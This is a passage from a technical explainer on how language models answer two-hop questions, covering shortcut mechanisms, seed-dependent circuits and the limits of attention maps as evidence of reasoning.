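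## Shortcuts that reach the answer without the bridge

A model can answer a two-hop question correctly without using the bridge. Suppose the question is which country hosted the Summer Olympics in the year Scarlett Johansson was born. The bridge is 1984, when Los Angeles hosted the Games, so the answer is the United States. But Johansson is American, and her name appears with "United States" in many documents, so a model could learn to connect the two without working out the year. It could also ignore her name and guess "United States" because that is a common answer to questions about countries.

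Pan and colleagues divide shortcuts into factual shortcuts, which connect a question directly to its answer, and structural heuristics, which exploit surface patterns. The table further sorts them by what the model uses. The attention patterns are what we would expect at the answer position, not measurements.

| What the model uses | Example | Expected attention pattern | Test that exposes it |
|---|---|---|---|
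| Source and answer seen together in training | Johansson and "United States" | Weight on the source, as in two-step recall | Hide the relations, or use invented facts |
| The second relation alone | A likely answer to "the country of" | Weight on the last few words, with none needed on the source | Hide or replace the source |
| Position in the prompt | The first colour in the box prompt | Weight on the first colour, little on who has which box | Exchange the boxes or reorder the sentences |
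| Surface arithmetic | Adding up the numbers in a problem without working out its variables | Weight spread over the numbers | Include steps that subtract a variable |

Another position rule is to copy the token a fixed number of places back. Guo and colleagues' network relied on another surface pattern while it was still guessing among the targets.

When the facts are in the prompt, a rule based on position should let the model reach the answer without the bridge. If the model has to recall the facts from its parameters instead, a large attention weight on "Johansson" is as ambiguous as one on "Imagine" in the earlier example. *Tracing Knowledge and Reasoning in LLMs* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) measures, on 24 benchmarks, how widely the last token of a question spreads its attention. The paper treats the results as descriptive and makes no causal claims about reasoning.

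### Questions without the easy routes

One way to deal with shortcuts is to remove the questions that allow them. The researchers who had tested Llama 2 on the "Superstition" prompts did this in 2024 with the SOCRATES dataset. They excluded questions whose source and answer might have appeared together in training. Developers rarely publish their training data, so the researchers searched public text collections instead. They also removed questions that a model could answer by guessing or from part of the wording.

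The score counts only questions for which the model knows both facts. Claude 3.5 Sonnet answered 82.6% of these correctly when the bridge was a country, but only 6.7% when it was a year. The country result is good evidence of latent reasoning, although a pair missing from public collections could still appear in private training data. An average over all questions can hide the fact that a model combines facts well through one kind of bridge but almost never through another.

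These scores are now mainly of historical interest. In *Recent LLMs can do 2-hop and 3-hop latent no-CoT reasoning*, Gemini 3 Pro answered several questions that go through a year. One asked for the day of the month on which a Nobel laureate in literature was born, giving the prize year as 1900 plus the atomic number of lanthanum. The intended route goes from 57 to 1957 to Albert Camus. The test differs from SOCRATES, and the model calculates the year instead of recalling it, but years can clearly now serve as bridges.

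Greenblatt also left out phrases that work almost like names. Writers so often describe Andrew Johnson as "the 17th US president" that a model may link the phrase directly to him, which makes a two-hop question closer to a one-hop question.

Greenblatt's results also show why success on one question can mislead. With filler tokens, Gemini 3 Pro was right in 80% of attempts when asked to name the element whose atomic number equals Euler's age at death plus the number of faces on a cube. It scored only 36% on a larger set of similar questions. Greenblatt considers the Euler question somewhat easier than most.

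### What the source's hidden state contains

Instead of discarding the questions that allow shortcuts, Yang, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *Unveiling Internal Reasoning Modes in LLMs*, kept them for comparison. They tested eight models and built two sets of questions for each, one for shortcuts and one for latent reasoning. A question went into the shortcut set if it met any of these conditions:

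- **Exact match:** the model's answer changed or became wrong when synonyms replaced words in the question, which suggests that it had memorised the wording.
- **Pattern and answer:** the model was still right when the researchers hid the source.
- **Source and answer:** the model was still right when they hid the relations.

The Llama 2 7B analysis began with 4,728 questions. The three tests flagged 132, 728 and 1,018 of them as shortcut questions, or 1,878 in total. A question entered the reasoning set only if none of the tests flagged it and it had a single correct answer. The model also had to recall both facts and use the expected bridge when it wrote out its steps. The reasoning set contained 328 questions, and the remaining 2,522 were in neither set.

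The tests show that a shortcut is available, but not that the model uses it when given the full question. Hiding a relation may not even remove the two-step route. If a prompt asks for the capital of the [hidden] of the Eiffel Tower, a model could infer that the missing word is "country" and then look up the capital of France.

Yang and colleagues next used attention knockout to stop the answer position from attending to the source, in windows of seven layers for Llama 2 7B and ten for Llama 2 13B. The largest drop in the answer's probability was 40% to 50% in both sets of questions. The drop occurred mostly in the middle to upper layers for both sets, though slightly earlier for shortcut questions. Blocking either relation alone had little effect. The answer position therefore depends on the source in much the same way whether or not the model uses the bridge, so the attention pattern is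 unlikely to show whether it did.

The information at the source did differ. The researchers applied the logit lens to the state at the source's last token and took the 1,000 highest-ranked tokens. For Machu Picchu, whose country is the bridge in a question about language, these included "Peru". They then collected words for each entity (the source, the bridge and the answer) from Wikipedia paragraphs about it, leaving out common words and word fragments. An entity's attribute rate, AR, is the share of those 1,000 tokens that appear in its collection.

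| Attribute rate of | Llama 2 7B, shortcut | Llama 2 7B, reasoning | Llama 2 13B, shortcut | Llama 2 13B, reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Source | 48% | 53% | 52% | 54% |
| Bridge | 5% | 58% | 8% | 61% |
| Answer | 35% | 38% | 38% | 40% |

Only the bridge differs much between the two sets. This led to the Attribute Rate Ratio:

ARR = log(AR(bridge) / AR(answer)).

The researchers calculate the ratio over several consecutive layers, around the point where the attribute rates level off. They classify a positive value as latent reasoning and a value of zero or below as a shortcut. Using natural logarithms and the average rates for Llama 2 7B, the ratio is log(58/38), or about 0.42, for reasoning questions and log(5/35), or about −1.95, for shortcut questions.

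Across the eight models, the ARR's classifications matched those of the filtering tests for 89% to 92% of shortcut questions and 86% to 89% of reasoning questions. This match doesn't independently confirm what each model did. Because shortcut questions are much more common, they would make up about 180 of the roughly 470 questions that the ARR would label as reasoning in Llama 2 7B's two sets.

To test whether the bridge matters, Yang and colleagues weakened bridge-related tokens in the source's state while trying to preserve tokens related to the answer. This made the correct answer less likely on reasoning questions, but the effect was smaller in the larger model. Running the same edit on shortcut questions would be a useful control, because the edit might also harm performance in general.

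In a second, more specific experiment, the researchers fine-tuned Llama 2 7B on text that puts source and answer close together, to encourage a direct link. On reasoning questions, the bridge's attribute rate fell from 58% to 27%, while the answer's rate hardly changed (38% to 37%). This made the average ratio negative, as expected if the ARR tracks the use of shortcuts.

### Cues in the prompt

Models can also learn to rely on cues in the prompt. *Do Latent Tokens Think?* (2025) tested this with COCONUT, which trains a model to feed its internal states back in as inputs instead of writing out its steps. The researchers planted cues in the text that accompanies questions from HotpotQA, a multi-hop dataset. Models trained without cues scored slightly above 60% regardless of where the cues pointed.

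After training with cues that pointed to the correct answer, accuracy was close to 100% when the cue was right and almost zero when it was wrong. It was 13% on the original questions, which had no cue. Reliance on the cue had therefore largely replaced the ability to answer from the text, and tests with only correct cues would not have revealed this.

The share of errors that followed the cue rose from 20% after the first pass through the training data to nearly 100% after the second, which introduced the latent steps. The researchers conclude that COCONUT encourages shortcuts. The timing alone is weak evidence for this, because the second pass also gave the model more practice with the cue.

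### Chaining the numbers

Arithmetic problems allow a less obvious shortcut:

> a = 6 + 2, b = a − 3, c = b + 4

Suppose a = 6 + 2, b = a − 3 and c = b + 4. Working step by step gives a = 8, b = 5 and c = 9. But a model could also get 9 by stringing the numbers together as 6 + 2 − 3 + 4, without working out a or b separately. This shortcut fails if the second step is b = 10 − a. The correct value of c is then 6, but stringing the numbers together gives 22, or 2 if the model subtracts the 10.

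In *Implicit Reasoning in Transformers is Reasoning through Shortcuts*, Lin, Xie and colleagues (2025) trained 12-layer transformers on problems of this kind with one to five steps, using arithmetic modulo 23 to keep the numbers small. When the steps always came in order, the network learned to solve the problems perfectly. It also did well on longer problems, scoring 99% on those with six steps and nearly 90% on those with seven.

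This network does seem to calculate one step at a time. When the researchers patched activations between two problems with different numbers but the same intermediate result, the effect faded after the step that produced that result. They also limited how far back each token could attend. Each step takes six tokens, and accuracy fell to zero with a window of six, which covers only the current step. It recovered quickly once the window reached the previous step's result. The answer position therefore doesn't have to read the early steps directly, and the network can have a bypass and still reason step by step.

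The researchers then trained a new network on data with the steps shuffled. It solved only about 40% of five-step problems. The table shows its accuracy by the number of steps that subtract a variable, as in 10 − a.

| Order of the steps in the test | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| In order | 92% | 20% | 4% | 5% | 3% |
| Reversed | 90% | 10% | 4% | 3% | 3% |
| Random | 90% | 9% | 3% | 2% | 2% |

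Training on steps in varying order produced the shortcut, but reordering the steps in test problems does little to expose it, because the numbers add up to the same total in any order. Problems that subtract a variable expose it readily. Their difficulty alone is unlikely to explain this, since the network trained on ordered steps was only slightly less accurate on them.

GPT-4o showed a similar weakness when it had to answer three-step problems immediately. Its accuracy fell from nearly 100% to about 30% when two steps subtracted a variable, and it did better on nine-step problems without such steps. Lin and colleagues conclude that large language models probably rely on the same shortcut. The evidence for GPT-4o is weaker because no version of it is known to work step by step and could serve as a comparison, and because it is now an old model.

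### A direct link that no training example contains

A network can form a direct link between source and answer without seeing them together. In *Unveiling the Mechanisms of Multi-Hop Reasoning in Transformers via Identity Bridge*, Lin, Chen and Xu (2025) trained networks on separate facts, such as "Russ's spouse is Hay" and "Hay's birthplace is Showing", and tested them on unseen two-hop questions. The networks failed, as did those in Balesni and colleagues' experiments.

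The researchers then added another kind of training example, in which the network receives "Hay" and has to output "Hay". They call this an identity bridge. It trains the networks to treat the bridge as the same entity whether it is an input or an output, and adding these examples was enough for them to answer new two-hop questions. When the researchers kept only some of the examples, accuracy closely matched the proportion they kept.

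A network with a single layer and uniform attention, which gives every token the same weight, can also answer two-step questions. It cannot look up one fact and then use it to find another, and its attention pattern is the same whatever the facts are. Each input token has a score for every possible output, and the network adds up these scores and picks the output with the highest total. For "Russ, spouse, birthplace", the scores for "birthplace" are higher for cities than for people. The scores for "Russ" therefore have to be higher for "Showing" than for other cities, although no training example connects "Russ" with "Showing".

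This happens because training favours simple score tables. Because the network stores its table as the product of two learned matrices, gradient descent tends towards the table that fits the training data with the smallest nuclear norm (the sum of its singular values). This favours tables of low rank, in which many rows share the same few patterns.

In this small example of the effect, each number below is how far a score stands out from those of other people or other cities. Training requires three of them to be at least 1, and we set these to exactly 1 for simplicity.

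| Input | Score for "Hay" | Score for "Showing" |
|---|---|---|
| Russ | 1 (first fact) | x (no training example) |
| Hay | 1 (identity bridge) | 1 (second fact) |

The nuclear norm of this table is

√(3 + x² + 2|1 − x|).

If x is 0, the norm is √5, or about 2.24. The norm is smallest, at 2, when x is 1 and the two rows are identical. Connecting Russ to Showing therefore gives the simplest table that fits the facts.

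Without the identity bridge, Hay's score for "Hay" is also free. Setting both free scores to 0 gives a norm of 2, and so does setting both to 1, so the norm of this part no longer favors connecting Russ to Showing. For the full table, Lin and colleagues prove that the one-layer network gets every two-hop question right with the identity bridge and every one wrong without it. The proof covers one relation per hop and relies on a technical assumption about the form of the solution. The result with the bridge also requires many entities.

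They call this solution a shortcut, and they looked for the same direct link in pretrained models. They fine-tuned models on separate facts, then prompted them with only the source and the second relation, as in "[the novel] was born in the city of", leaving out the author. The author's birthplace became more likely on questions the models had learned to answer, but only slightly more so on those they still got wrong.

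This test has the same weakness as hiding a relation in the Eiffel Tower question. Novels don't have birthplaces, so a model might infer that the prompt is about the author and still look up both facts.

Adding more first relations gives better evidence. If the network also has to answer questions about Russ's boss and teacher, his row must give high scores to the birthplaces of his spouse, boss and teacher. The row for "spouse" is the same for every source, so adding it to his row cannot reliably pick out the right city. As the number of first relations rose from one to nine, accuracy fell in both the one-layer network and a standard 12-layer GPT-2, which suggests that GPT-2 relies on a similar link. Accuracy also fell in three newer designs.

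Stronger weight decay (a penalty on large weights) or smaller initial weights restored much of the accuracy. GPT-2's state for "Russ's spouse" also moved closer to its state for "Hay". The identity bridge can therefore also help a network learn something closer to two-step reasoning.

### When a direct link depends on both facts

If "shortcut" means any route that skips the bridge when the model answers, the one-layer network takes one, since it cannot find Hay first. But its link between Russ and Showing differs from the one between Johansson and the United States, because it exists only if the network has learned that Russ's spouse is Hay and that Hay was born in Showing.

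*Feature Resemblance* (Xu, Yan and Zhang, 2026) describes the same training method as a form of analogical reasoning. In this account, the identity bridge makes the network represent Russ and Hay in nearly the same way, so what the network learns about Hay also applies to Russ. In GPT-2, adding the identity bridge raised the cosine similarity between such pairs from 0.02 to 0.96 and accuracy from 0% to 99.7%.

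They also trained GPT-2 on pairs of entities that share a property. When it learned the shared property first and a new fact about one entity later, it applied the new fact to the other entity in every case. When the order was reversed, it did so in only 0.7% of cases. Memorising a pair of source and answer could not produce this transfer, which is a good reason to give the two shortcuts different names.

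Xu and colleagues' two-hop test, however, contains only the source and the second relation. A network that passes it gives Showing as the birthplace of Russ himself, when Showing is where his spouse was born. By the same logic, it would name Yoko Ono as the spouse of the song "Imagine". This causes no errors in their task because the sources have no birthplaces of their own, but real people do. The method is a shortcut if that term means a method that works only because the test is too narrow.

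By that standard, chaining numbers is a shortcut only for some problems. When no step subtracts a variable, a chain such as 6 + 2 − 3 + 4 is correct algebra, and a person might solve the problem the same way. The network trained on ordered steps uses the bridge, since it computes every intermediate value, but it also depends on the steps in its training data being in order. Lin and colleagues point out that the value it needs always comes from the previous step, so it never has to keep track of the variables' names.

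One could test the two descriptions of the link between Russ and Showing by retraining the network on a new birthplace for Hay. If Russ has a separate link to Showing, the network's answer about his spouse's birthplace should stay the same. That answer should change along with the answer about Hay if the network treats Russ as a near copy of her.

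## Why training runs end with different mechanisms

Two training runs can use the same architecture, box prompts and settings but different seeds, which are the numbers that fix random choices such as the initial weights and the order of the examples. The resulting networks may both answer every test question correctly but do so in different ways.

Training runs can end with different mechanisms because training adjusts a network only according to how well it predicts tokens. Two mechanisms that make the same predictions on every training example have the same loss (the measure of error that training reduces), so the loss can't determine which one the network learns. Balesni and colleagues point out that the loss is the same whether a model memorises the answer to a two-hop question or works it out from two facts.

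Some mechanisms give the same answers even on new prompts, as long as the prompts have the same form. Sequential lookup and the double induction head, which Guo and colleagues compare, both give Ann's colour correctly when "Ann has box 3" comes first, whichever box she has. A researcher has to look inside the network to tell them apart. Other mechanisms give the same answers only on the training data. For example, if the right colour comes first in every training prompt, always outputting the first colour works as well on those prompts as following the boxes.

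Gradient descent can favour one of the two outcomes even when both have equal loss. It did so in the networks that linked Russ to Showing, because this gave the simplest table of scores. Seeds matter most when gradient descent does not favour either outcome strongly enough to decide the result.

Models trained with different seeds can have almost the same loss but make different predictions. *Pre-training under infinite compute* (2025) reports the standard deviation of the loss for sets of five models with 300 million parameters. It was 0.0082 when both the initial weights and the data order varied, 0.0076 when only the weights varied, and 0.0072 when only the order varied. Combining the predictions of several models lowered the loss, which could not happen if they all predicted the same thing.

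### Describing a network by what its heads do

Musat and colleagues (2026) studied how a transformer's initial weights determine which mechanism it learns for inductive reasoning tasks. They first found a simpler way to describe what attention layers learn in a broad class of lookup tasks, including two-hop questions in context. They describe the attention weights as a sum of simple actions, such as "attend to the previous position" and "output the token that head 3 retrieved", each with its own strength.

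A two-layer network with one head per layer has 28 possible actions, and only four grew noticeably during training. Three of them together form an induction head. The fourth depends only on the last token and outputs a memorised partner for it.

Musat and colleagues prove that if the weights start as a combination of these actions, they remain such a combination throughout idealised training. In their experiments, other starting weights moved towards such a combination, but they do not prove that this must happen. The main proof covers networks without MLPs and assumes that all tokens start with vectors at right angles to each other.

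This description also shows how training data can favour one mechanism over another. The network learns the memorised partners first, and they are enough to answer some of the questions. Let r be the share of questions about rare tokens, which have no memorised partner, and let v be the share of the other questions for which the memorised partner is wrong. Once the network has memorised the partners, the gradient that strengthens the induction head shrinks to about

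r + (1 − r)v

of its original size. If r is 0.1 and v is 0.2, it is 28% of what it would otherwise be. The induction head still develops, but later. If r and v are both zero, the memorised answer is always right and the gradient almost disappears. A few training examples on which two rules disagree can therefore be enough for the loss to favour one of them.

### Three places for one induction head

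An induction head needs one head to copy the previous token and another, in a later layer, to find the match. A three-layer network with one head per layer can therefore build it in three ways. All three give the same answers, so the loss does not determine which one forms.

Musat and colleagues trained several thousand of these networks on one-hop lookup, with four pairs of tokens followed by a question. They varied the starting strengths of two actions and set all the others to zero:

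- **A:** layer 2 looks for a match among the copies made in layer 1.
- **B:** layer 3 looks for a match among the copies made in layer 2.

After training, they kept one circuit at a time and counted the one with the lowest loss as the winner.

| Circuit | Starting strengths that helped it win | Which of the two it uses |
|---|---|---|
| Copy in layer 1, match in layer 2 | Large A and large B | A |
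| Copy in layer 1, match in layer 3 | Large A | Neither |
| Copy in layer 2, match in layer 3 | Large B | B |

A circuit's starting strength alone therefore can't predict whether training will end with that circuit. Musat and colleagues suggest that the two circuits that copy in layer 1 help each other because they share that step, while the third competes with both. A large B would then help the first circuit indirectly by strengthening the third, which holds back the second.

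The researchers also plot the training of 12 seeds, which they say appears to support this explanation, but they do not report how many seeds ended with each circuit. The proportions in the larger experiment would be a poor guide to ordinary training because they depend on the chosen range of starting strengths. The researchers also removed all but seven actions after every training step. The experiment is good evidence that initial weights can determine which circuit a run ends with, but in a much simplified network.

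These networks all use the same method but in different layers, so their attention patterns would differ. The answer position attends to the matching token in layer 2 in the first circuit and in layer 3 in the other two. Someone who compared only the last layer across seeds could wrongly conclude that some networks had found the answer without attending to it.

### Two trained two-hop networks

Musat and colleagues also examined two five-layer networks trained on two-hop questions. They removed actions one at a time, starting with those that mattered least, until only a small circuit was left. The main steps were in layers 1, 3 and 4 of one network and layers 1, 2 and 3 of the other.

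| | Layers 1, 3 and 4 | Layers 1, 2 and 3 |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy of the full network | 94% | 91% |
| Accuracy of the recovered circuit | 92% (7 actions) | 84% (5 actions) |
| Accuracy of the four main actions alone | 59% | 72% |

The remaining actions are not part of any standard induction circuit, but the first network clearly depends on them. A diagram of only the four main steps would leave out much of what makes the network accurate.

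In the training data, the fact that contains the answer comes first, as in this version of the box prompt:

> 3 red 7 blue Ann 3 Ben 7 Ann

The recovered actions suggest that both networks combine the facts at the tokens that state them. The "3" in "Ann 3" retrieves "red", and the last "Ann" then reads "red" from that "3". The networks seem to differ in how the last "Ann" finds the "3" when it picks up the answer. One matches the name, while the other returns to a position it found in an earlier layer. In both cases, the answer position reads the intermediate fact and can skip "3 red", so neither pattern is a bypass.

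The paper lists only one seed for this experiment, so it is unclear whether the seed caused the difference. Two networks are also too few to show how common either circuit is. No published study appears to have trained many two-hop models from different seeds and counted how many learn a bypass.

### The latest value or the rarest

The best measurements of how a learned rule varies between runs come from a different task. Liao and Liang (2026), in *Shortcut Before Circuit*, studied how transformers choose between conflicting facts. This is not two-hop lookup, because a single statement contains the answer. In terms of boxes, a prompt might be:

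> Ann has box 3. Ann has box 3. Ann has box 3. Ann has box 7. Ben has box 5. Ann has box

The right answer is 7 because that is the box in the latest statement about Ann. It is also the box that appears least often with her name. In every training document, the rule "take the latest value" gives the same answer as the rule "take the rarest value, or the more recent one if there is a tie".

Liao and Liang varied the number of copies of the old value (3, 5, 8, 12 or 16) and the typical number of statements between the update and the question (2, 3, 5, 8 or 16). They trained an eight-layer transformer with 26 million parameters on each of the 25 combinations, with three seeds each. All 75 runs reached at least 99.9% accuracy.

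To separate the two rules, they edited test documents as follows:

1. Keep the first copy of the old value.
2. Change every other copy of it to the new value.
3. Measure how the odds of the old value against the new one change.

The edited example mentions box 3 once and box 7 three times. The right answer is still 7, because the last statement about Ann has not changed. If the model uses only the latest value, the odds of box 3, the old value, should not change. They should rise if the model favours rare values, and fall if repetition makes a value more likely to be chosen. The main measure is the share of documents, from up to 400 per run, in which the odds of the old value rise. A share near 0.5 means the edit has no consistent effect.

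| Copies of the old value | Typical distance | Seed 0 | Seed 1 | Seed 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 8 | 0.098 | 0.477 | 0.977 |
| 3 | 5 | 0.126 | 0.972 | 0.270 |
| 5 | 2 | 0.781 | 0.175 | 0.967 |
| 8 | 3 | 0.992 | 0.997 | 0.985 |
| 12 | 5 | 0.997 | 0.995 | 1.000 |

In 13 of the 25 settings, the results differed by more than 0.3 across the three seeds. The widest range was 0.098 to 0.977, while the standard error from testing a limited number of documents was about 0.025. Repeating a run with the same seed reproduced its training loss exactly, so numerical noise does not explain the differences.

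In the widest case, the two rules are not equally strong, but the measure doesn't show this because it counts only the direction of each change. With seed 0, the odds of the old value fell by a median of only about 2%, so that network was very close to using the latest value alone. With seed 2, the odds typically rose two- to fivefold. Rarity clearly affected that network, although a change in odds does not necessarily change the answer.

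### Why some settings agree

Liao and Liang attribute the variation to the two rules having equal loss. Equal loss allows runs to differ but does not determine how much, because the rules also agree on every training document in the settings where all three seeds gave nearly the same result. Something about training other than the loss must have favoured rarity in those settings. On average, the share rose from 0.48 with three copies of the old value to 0.96 with twelve, then fell to 0.88 with sixteen.

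A useful control would add training documents in which the latest value is not the rarest. If equal loss causes the variation, the results should then vary less across seeds. Liao and Liang acknowledge that they lack this comparison, because the two rules give the same answer in all their settings.

The length of the training schedule also affects the result. Doubling it, with the same seed and data, moved the share by as much as 0.55. In one run, the network had learned to look up values by step 5,000, but the share was still 0.34 at step 10,000. It reached 0.86 at step 12,000, while accuracy stayed at 100%. A researcher who stopped at step 10,000 would have drawn the opposite conclusion from one who continued, and neither the accuracy nor the loss would have indicated that the share was about to change.

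More training might eventually reduce the differences between seeds, but in the most variable setting they did not shrink between steps 8,000 and 16,000. The average range there was 0.88 both before and after step 12,000.

### Copying from a fixed distance

Before the networks learn to look up the right name, many follow a simpler rule and copy the value at a fixed distance from the end of the prompt, regardless of the question.

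Each statement has four tokens, and so does the question. If D statements come between the update and the question, the answer is token number

4D + 6

counting back from the end. For D = 1, 2 or 3, it is the 10th, 14th or 18th token from the end. A network that always copies the 10th is right whenever D is 1. If all n possible distances are equally likely, the rule can be right at most 1/n of the time.

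| Possible distances | Highest accuracy of the rule | Accuracy before learning the lookup |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 33.3% | 32.5% |
| 7 | 14.3% | 10.5% |
| 9 | 11.1% | 7.7% |

With three possible distances, two separate networks came within about 2% of the limit, which is strong evidence that they used this rule. Another test showed that they could hardly match values to names. The agreement with the limit is looser when there are more distances, and a fifth network, with seven possible distances, learned neither the shortcut nor the lookup. Most of these measurements come from extra runs with only two copies of the old value, where the networks used the shortcut for longest.

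Testing a network too early can give a misleading result. In 32 of the 75 main runs, the last test before the lookup formed gave a share below 0.20. These networks could not yet look up values by name, even though their low shares look like a preference for repeated values. The edit changes values at many positions, so a network that copies from a fixed position could respond to it by accident. Liao and Liang consider this a natural explanation for the low shares but could not test it.

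### What stays the same between runs

The lookup forms at a more consistent time. Liao and Liang identified this time as the step where training loss fell fastest. The table gives the average step over the five distances.

| Copies of the old value | Seed 0 | Seed 1 | Seed 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 5,500 | 6,100 | 4,220 |
| 5 | 1,740 | 2,660 | 1,960 |
| 8 | 740 | 1,180 | 820 |
| 12 | 400 | 420 | 400 |
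| 16 | 400 | 400 | 375 |

With more repetition, the lookup formed earlier for every seed until the times levelled off at about 400 steps. The lookup achieves a lower loss than copying from a fixed distance because only the lookup answers every question. These times are averages, and individual runs with three copies ranged from 1,900 to 9,600 steps. The training data therefore predict the order of the averages better than the timing of any one run.

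Liao and Liang also split each run's test documents by how many copies of the old value they contained. In 65 of the 75 runs, repetition had a larger effect in documents with more copies, in whichever direction the run already leaned.

A mechanism can also form the same way in every run, particularly when the task leaves few other ways to succeed. *What needs to go right for an induction head?* (2024) used five seeds and reports that its main results on the smaller circuits within an induction head held across them. In that study, accuracy was higher when induction heads were stronger.

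### A large difference on two-hop questions

The random seed also reportedly had a large effect in a two-hop experiment. When Balesni and colleagues put both facts of a chain in the same training document, adding facts about other chains lowered Llama 3 8B's accuracy. A reader who reran this experiment reported in a forum comment that one seed gave about 25% accuracy, compared with about 5% in the original paper. One of the researchers replied that the variance was high and that the paper's figures were averages over three seeds.

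The commenter guessed that fine-tuning usually strengthens a memorisation circuit but sometimes a two-hop circuit instead. This is plausible, but the result is informal and comes from one seed. The commenter also describes no test of the model's internal mechanism. If each document contained three other chains, as the comment implies, a model could also score 25% by remembering which four cities appeared together and guessing among them. Counting how often the model's wrong answers came from the same document would help rule this out.

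### How much one run can support

One training run is enough to show that a mechanism is possible. Guo and colleagues' network shows that a transformer can learn sequential lookup, even if other seeds would lead to something else. One run is also enough to support a claim about the model it produced. The result of swapping Texas for California inside Claude 3.5 Haiku holds for that model, regardless of how another training run would have turned out.

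A single run says very little about how often a mechanism occurs. Suppose that k runs with different seeds all learn the same one. With 95% confidence, the chance that a new run would learn something else could still be as high as

1 − 0.05^(1/k).

| Runs that all agree | 1 | 3 | 5 | 12 | 30 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Highest plausible chance of a different mechanism | 95% | 63% | 45% | 22% | 10% |

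Testing the same network on more questions does not lower these figures. In Liao and Liang's most variable setting, two of the three runs gave results in opposite directions, and both were extremely unlikely to be chance (p-values below 10⁻⁵⁰), so each result was reliable for its own network. Several explanations can also be valid for a single trained network, and testing it on more questions does not resolve that either.

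To show that some feature of the training data causes a bypass, researchers would need several runs with that feature and several without it, and the difference between the two groups would have to be clearly larger than the differences between seeds. Comparing one run from each group can give the wrong direction for the effect. In Liao and Liang's runs, the average score across all distances and seeds rose from 0.48 with three copies of the old value to 0.77 with five. But at a typical distance of eight, one run with three copies scored 0.977 and one with five scored 0.798, so comparing only those two would suggest that repetition makes networks less sensitive to rarity.

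## What an attention pattern alone can and cannot show

If an attention map shows the answer position attending to "Ann has box 3", people often conclude that the model reasoned through the box, and if it doesn't, they conclude that the model took a shortcut.

Both rules have failed in trained networks. Guo and colleagues' network attended to the bridge while it was still guessing among the targets. The arithmetic network that Lin, Xie and colleagues trained on ordered steps computed every intermediate value, although its answer position did not need to read the early steps. The rules fail because the output depends on more than attention weights.

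### What the weights leave out

Suppose a model has to choose between "red" and "blue". Call the score of "red" minus the score of "blue" the lead of "red". At the answer position, and ignoring the normalisation step that most models apply, one layer changes it as follows:

lead after the layer = lead before it + Σ αc + lead added by the MLP.

The sum covers every token in every head, where α is the attention weight on a token and c is the lead that the token's value would add if the token had all the weight. An attention map shows only α. The numbers in the next four examples are invented.

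A large weight can fall on a value that adds almost nothing. Suppose a head puts 0.80 of its weight on the "3" in "Ann has box 3", where c, the amount added to the lead per unit of weight, is 0.1, and 0.05 on "red", where c is 10. The "3" adds 0.08 to the lead and "red" adds 0.5, so "red" contributes about six times as much with a sixteenth of the weight. If the two tokens swapped weights and c values, the map would look like a bypass, but the intermediate fact would contribute most to the lead.

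*Attention Approximates Sparse Distributed Memory* (2021) gives a similar case, in which a weight of 0.1 on a vector of length 20 counts for twice as much as the full weight on a vector of length 1. *Attention is Not Only a Weight* (2020) proposes measuring ‖αf(x)‖, the length of the vector that a token contributes, where f(x) is the token's value after the head has converted it for the residual stream. This value-weighted attention would correct the map in the first example, but it does not measure the vector's direction, and a long vector that raises "red" and "blue" equally has a c of zero.

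A token's position can also carry content from another token. Suppose the answer position puts 0.90 of its attention on "red" and only 0.02 on the "3" in "Ann has box 3". One layer earlier, "red" put 0.80 of its attention on that "3". Multiplying the weights along the route through "red" gives 0.90 × 0.80 = 0.72, compared with 0.02 for the direct route. The box number may therefore have had a large influence on the answer, even though the answer position puts little attention on it directly. The product is only a rough guide because it leaves out the value vectors at both steps.

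Heads can cancel each other. Suppose two heads each put 0.70 of their attention on the "3", but c is +3 in one and −3 in the other. They add 2.1 and −2.1 to the lead, so together they don't affect the choice of colour. Both attention maps, and their average, still show 0.70 on the intermediate fact.

Finally, part of the computation can happen outside attention. If an earlier layer has already brought the colour to the answer position, "red" might enter the last layer with a lead of 3.0. If the heads in that layer then subtract 0.2 and the MLP adds 0.5, the final lead is 3.3. The last layer's attention map relates only to the heads' contribution of −0.2. When the facts are stored in the weights, an MLP can supply the answer itself, as Biran and colleagues found for many two-hop questions.

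The highest attention weight can fall on a part of the input that counts against the model's prediction. In *Rethinking Attention-Model Explainability through Faithfulness Violation Test*, Liu, Li and colleagues (2022) removed or masked the part of each input with the highest weight and checked whether the model became less confident in its prediction. Confidence should fall if that part had supported the prediction, but it rose for 31% of Yelp reviews, 28% of news articles and 40% of questions about images. Multiplying each weight by its gradient, which estimates whether more weight there would help or hurt the prediction, reduced these figures to 2%, 3% and 6%. Raw weights and value-weighted attention were among the worst methods because neither can be negative.

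These tests show that a highly weighted input often works against the prediction, but they do not show that separate heads cancel each other out. Removing an input also changes the states of the other inputs, so the effect on the prediction may not have come through the attention weight.

### Different weights, same prediction

*Attention is not Explanation* (Jain and Wallace, 2019) makes the best-known argument about attention as explanation, but it studies an older kind of model, recurrent networks called BiLSTMs. A BiLSTM reads a text word by word in both directions and produces a hidden state for each word. A single attention layer then takes a weighted average of these states, and the network makes its prediction from that average.

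They first tested whether different attention weights would change the network's prediction. They shuffled the weights at random, and they also searched for weights as different as possible from the originals that changed the prediction by no more than 0.01 (0.05 for question answering). In one negative film review, the original weights highlighted the word "waste", while an alternative set highlighted "was" and produced the same prediction. Shuffling the weights for this review changed the output by a median of only 0.006. Very different weights that barely changed the prediction existed for many texts in every dataset, though they were harder to find when a few words determined the prediction, as in the medical records of patients with diabetes.

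They also compared the weights with gradients, which measure how much a small change to each word would affect the output. They measured agreement with Kendall's τ, which is 1 when two rankings agree completely and 0 when they are unrelated. One of their datasets, bAbI, includes questions that require two facts in sequence. On these, the average correlation was 0.17 for the recurrent network and 0.84 for a simpler network that processes each word separately before the attention layer.

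Jain and Wallace suspect that the difference comes from mixing. A recurrent network's hidden state at "was" can contain information from the whole review, so an attention weight on "was" may reflect other words. The simpler network doesn't combine words before the attention layer, so each weight applies to a single word. But that network was also much worse at answering questions, so the mixing that makes weights hard to interpret may also be what a model needs to connect two facts.

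*Attention is not not Explanation* (Wiegreffe and Pinter, 2019) raised two objections to Jain and Wallace's argument. First, Jain and Wallace had changed the attention weights separately for each text while leaving the rest of the network alone, so no trained network was known to produce the alternative weights. Second, a prediction can have more than one good explanation, so finding another set of weights does not make the original set meaningless.

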